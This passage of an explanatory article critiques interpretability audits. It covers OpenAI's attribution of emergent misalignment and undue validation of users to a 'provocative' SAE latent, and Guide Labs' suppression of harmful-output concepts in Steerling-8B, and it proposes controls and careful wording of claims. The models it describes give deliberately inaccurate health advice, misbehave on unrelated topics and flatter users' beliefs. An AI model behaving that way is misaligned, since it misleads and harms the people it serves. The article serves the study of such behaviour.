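In the first case, OpenAI had fine-tuned a model to give inaccurate health information, and the model also began to misbehave on unrelated topics, which is known as emergent misalignment. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of completions and selected the 100 latents with the largest difference in scores. The vocabulary tokens closest to these latents' directions included "outrage", "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy". They then steered with each latent, subtracting its direction in the misbehaving model and adding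 it in a separate model that behaved well. GPT-5 graded the new completions.

In the second case, a model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. Dupre la Tour and Mossing repeated the procedure with 148 pairs. In both cases, many of the top 100 latents changed the behaviour by more than random latents typically did. For comparison, they also selected 100 latents by the difference in activation between the misbehaving model and the well-behaved one. Fewer of these could steer the behaviour, and their average effect was smaller.

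Random latents are a necessary control here. Even if no latent had any effect, about 100 out of two million would have average scores at least 3.9 standard errors above zero, assuming normally distributed errors. Latents that are on the list only by chance should steer no better than random ones.

The comparison with activation differences is harder to interpret because the two methods used different data. The attribution method used examples of the behaviour itself, while the activation method only compared two models. The attribution method's advantage may therefore come partly from those examples and partly from the gradient.

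The same latent ranked first in both cases. Of all the selected latents, it also steered the well-behaved models most strongly towards misbehaviour, increasing misalignment by 53% and undue validation by 40%. These are presumably percentage points, at least for misalignment, since the well-behaved model had shown none before steering. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the latent the "provocative" feature because it is most active on heated political argument and steering with it produces aggressive and extreme text.

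Two unrelated rankings of two million latents would almost never have the same top latent, so the match is unlikely to be due to chance. But something other than the misbehaviour may have caused it. If the bad completions in both sets were more heated than the good ones, a latent for heated language could rank first in both. Applying the method to pairs of completions that differ in tone but contain no misbehaviour would test this.

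These results show that the latent *can* cause the behaviour, but not that it did so in the original completions. Steering adds a direction whether or not the latent was already active, so it mainly tests the slope and doesn't test the activation, which is what distinguishes attribution from the plain gradient. A latent with a steep slope could pass even if it was inactive on every prompt.

Steering also makes a much larger change than ablation. In the companion study, OpenAI added a vector at every token that was 0.4 times as long as a typical hidden state. If a typical hidden state has a length of 100 and the latent's projection is 3 above average, ablation moves the hidden state by 3 and steering moves it by 40. Steering far enough towards aggressive text will produce answers that a grader marks as misaligned, even if the original model gave its bad advice calmly.

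Subtracting the direction in the misbehaving model tests more directly what causes the misbehaviour, but a latent that can stop a behaviour doesn't necessarily cause it. In the companion study, many of the latents that best corrected misaligned models did little to make a normal model misbehave when OpenAI subtracted them.

A direct test would set a latent's projection to its average on the original prompts and recompute the log-probabilities of the two recorded completions. This requires no sampling or grader, and for 100 latents it takes 7,000 forward passes with 35 pairs or 29,600 with 148 pairs. Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't report such a test, so the scores alone justified only a shortlist for steering.

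### How Guide Labs suppressed concepts

Steerling-8B computes its logits from a sum of concepts, so an auditor can read each concept's contribution exactly. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes using these contributions to find the concepts behind harmful outputs and then intervening on them. On prompts from several harmful categories of the WildGuard dataset, the share that produced a harmful response fell from 80% to 29%.

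This result combines two interventions. One suppresses concepts found in a harmful output. The other, response steering, copies the concept activations of a refusal onto the prompt. Response steering doesn't depend on the audit, because it would produce the same refusal whatever had caused the harmful output. The text attributes the 51-point drop to both interventions together, although a figure caption could mean that each achieved it separately. Without a separate result for suppression, the drop isn't evidence that the audit found the right concepts. The post also sometimes describes the suppressed concepts as those that drove the output and sometimes as those that were active, and these can be different concepts.

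Even a separate figure for suppression would be a weak test of the scores. As Madsen and colleagues later explained, suppression in Steerling-8B pushes the hidden state away from the concept and also lowers the logits of tokens that the concept favours:

$$\ell_y \;\to\; \ell_y - \lambda \cdot \text{ReLU}(e_c \cdot W_y)$$

Here $e_c$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, $W_y$ holds the weights for token $y$, and $\lambda$ is the strength. The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. Without it, suppressing a concept about publishing raised the logits of unrelated words such as "breakpoints".

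The concept's activation doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose $e_c \cdot W_y$ is 2, the concept's learned direction already has length 1 and its activation is 0.5. Ablation lowers the logit by 1, but suppression with a strength of 3 lowers it by 6. If the concept was inactive, ablation changes nothing and suppression still lowers the logit by 6. Suppression can therefore reduce harmful text even when the concept played no part in producing it, much as a word filter can.

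Guide Labs compared the result with a LLaMA-8B model fine-tuned on 10,000 corrective examples and concluded that concept control had the larger effect. But LLaMA-8B is a different model, and the post doesn't give its rate of harmful responses before fine-tuning. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the method with differences between the models.

The post also doesn't give the number of prompts or identify the grader. It reports no control with random concepts and no test on harmless prompts, which matters because a model could reduce harmful responses to zero by refusing every request. Guide Labs acknowledged that it had only begun to stress-test the method's reliability.

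In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a random-concept control on Steerling-8B in a different task, spotting hazards in medical cases. Of the 132 hazards in physician-written cases, the model detected 47 and missed 85. For each case, the researchers chose 20 concepts whose activations differed between detected and missed hazards. In the most successful version of this test, they set these concepts to zero.

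| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.84). Without the control, the 17 corrections might have looked like a partial success.

The model's own randomness may explain many of these changes. If each answer were drawn independently at the original detection rate of 47 in 132, about 30 missed hazards would become detections and about 30 detections would become misses without any intervention. The random-concept result is close to these numbers, and Basu and colleagues generated their baseline with a setting that lets answers vary by chance. Rerunning the unaltered model would therefore be a useful second control.

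The study shows that changes after an intervention on Steerling-8B need not depend on which concepts the intervention targets. It doesn't refute Guide Labs' result, because the researchers used a different task and selected concepts by activation rather than contribution.

Guide Labs' audit also retrieved training documents similar in meaning to the model's outputs. The post said these documents had shaped the outputs, but in their later technical report, Madsen and colleagues call the method "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". The post could have accurately described the documents as similar documents in the training data.

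### What a report should state

Some of the doubts about both audits come from missing information. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use additive attribution. Three items define the question:

- the model and its target output
- the features and how the study groups and displays them
- the baseline

Four describe the method:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
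- the path or sampling scheme
- the mathematical properties that the scores satisfy
- the approximation error and any randomness

The last three concern the evidence:

- a randomisation check
- measures of faithfulness and stability
- the known failures that could apply

The checklist is for input features and excludes SAEs and concept bottlenecks. A checklist for concept scores also needs to cover the layer, the source of the concepts and the remainder. The table applies the main items to the two audits.

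| What to state | OpenAI | Guide Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Target output | log-probability of the bad completion minus that of the good one | logits of the generated tokens, as the later technical report explains |
| Layer | a middle layer, without its number | the step before the logits |
| Concept source | SAE directions, used as projections | concepts built into the model |
| Baseline | average over many prompts | zero |
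| Remainder | no figure | no figure for the audited outputs; about 12% of total logit magnitude on ordinary text |
| Tests | steering with selected and random latents | suppression and response steering combined |
| Missing tests | ablation on the original prompts | random concepts, harmless prompts, separate results for each intervention |

Madsen and colleagues measured the 12% after the second stage of training, which matches the released model's 1.35 trillion training tokens. A harmful output may have a much larger residual than ordinary text, so an audit should report the residual for the outputs it explains.

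With projections, the remainder needs a different definition, because scores for overlapping directions don't add up to a meaningful total. One option, which counts shared content only once, is to project $h_t - \bar{h}$ onto the space spanned by the reported directions, take its dot product with the gradient $g_t$, and subtract the result from $g_t \cdot (h_t - \bar{h})$. The difference is the first-order effect that the reported directions leave unexplained.

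Researchers should also report how many prompts and candidate concepts they used, whether they tested on new prompts, and any tests that failed. A reader can't judge a success without knowing how many interventions the researchers tried.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three kinds of claim. An association is a pattern in recorded data, such as a latent being more active before bad answers. An intervention claim describes what happens on average when someone changes an activation. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, such as whether the output for a particular prompt would have been different if the activation had been changed.

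One study compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. Language models annotated the claims, and the share ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model, so the figure is rough.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable, but an analyst can test one about a fixed completion by rerunning the prompt with one activation changed and measuring the completion's new log-probability. Establishing what the model would have written is harder because sampling is random. To account for this, the analyst can reuse the same random numbers or compare how often the behaviour occurs over many samples.

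Lin and Liu (2026), in another paper entitled *Position*, argue that a successful test doesn't by itself identify a mechanism. They ask authors to list the assumptions that connect the test to the mechanism, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions. For an SAE latent, one assumption is that the dictionary reflects the model's own concepts rather than an arbitrary division of the hidden state. If that assumption is false, a steering result still holds for the direction but doesn't support the claim that the model uses the named concept.

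For concept attribution, these distinctions suggest the following wording.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| The concept is more active before bad answers | "is associated with" |
| The concept has a high gradient-times-input score | "has an estimated effect of ... on this output" |
| Ablation changes the output on the original prompts | "setting the concept to its baseline changed the output by ..." |
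| Steering changes new answers | "adding this direction raised the rate of ..." |
| The effect is specific, holds on new prompts and survives tests of alternative explanations | "the model uses this concept when ..." |

A feature's score estimates how much the prediction changes over the whole distance between the feature's activation and its baseline. One of the misreadings that Sarpong and Commey list is treating the score as the effect of raising the activation by one unit. In the "Paris" example, "France" scored 3.0, but raising its activation by one unit raises the logit by only 1.5, the slope.

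A heading in Dupre la Tour and Mossing's post shows how easily the wording can go beyond the evidence:

> A "provocative" feature causes both phenomena

The text below it is more careful and describes what the feature can do when researchers steer with it. A heading has little room for qualifications, but a summary of the finding could read:

In both cases, the same SAE direction had the largest estimated effect on the log-probability of bad completions relative to good ones. The effects were estimated in a middle layer, using average activations as the baseline. Adding this direction to well-behaved models increased misalignment by 53% and undue validation by 40%. We did not test whether removing it from the original prompts would have made the bad completions less likely.
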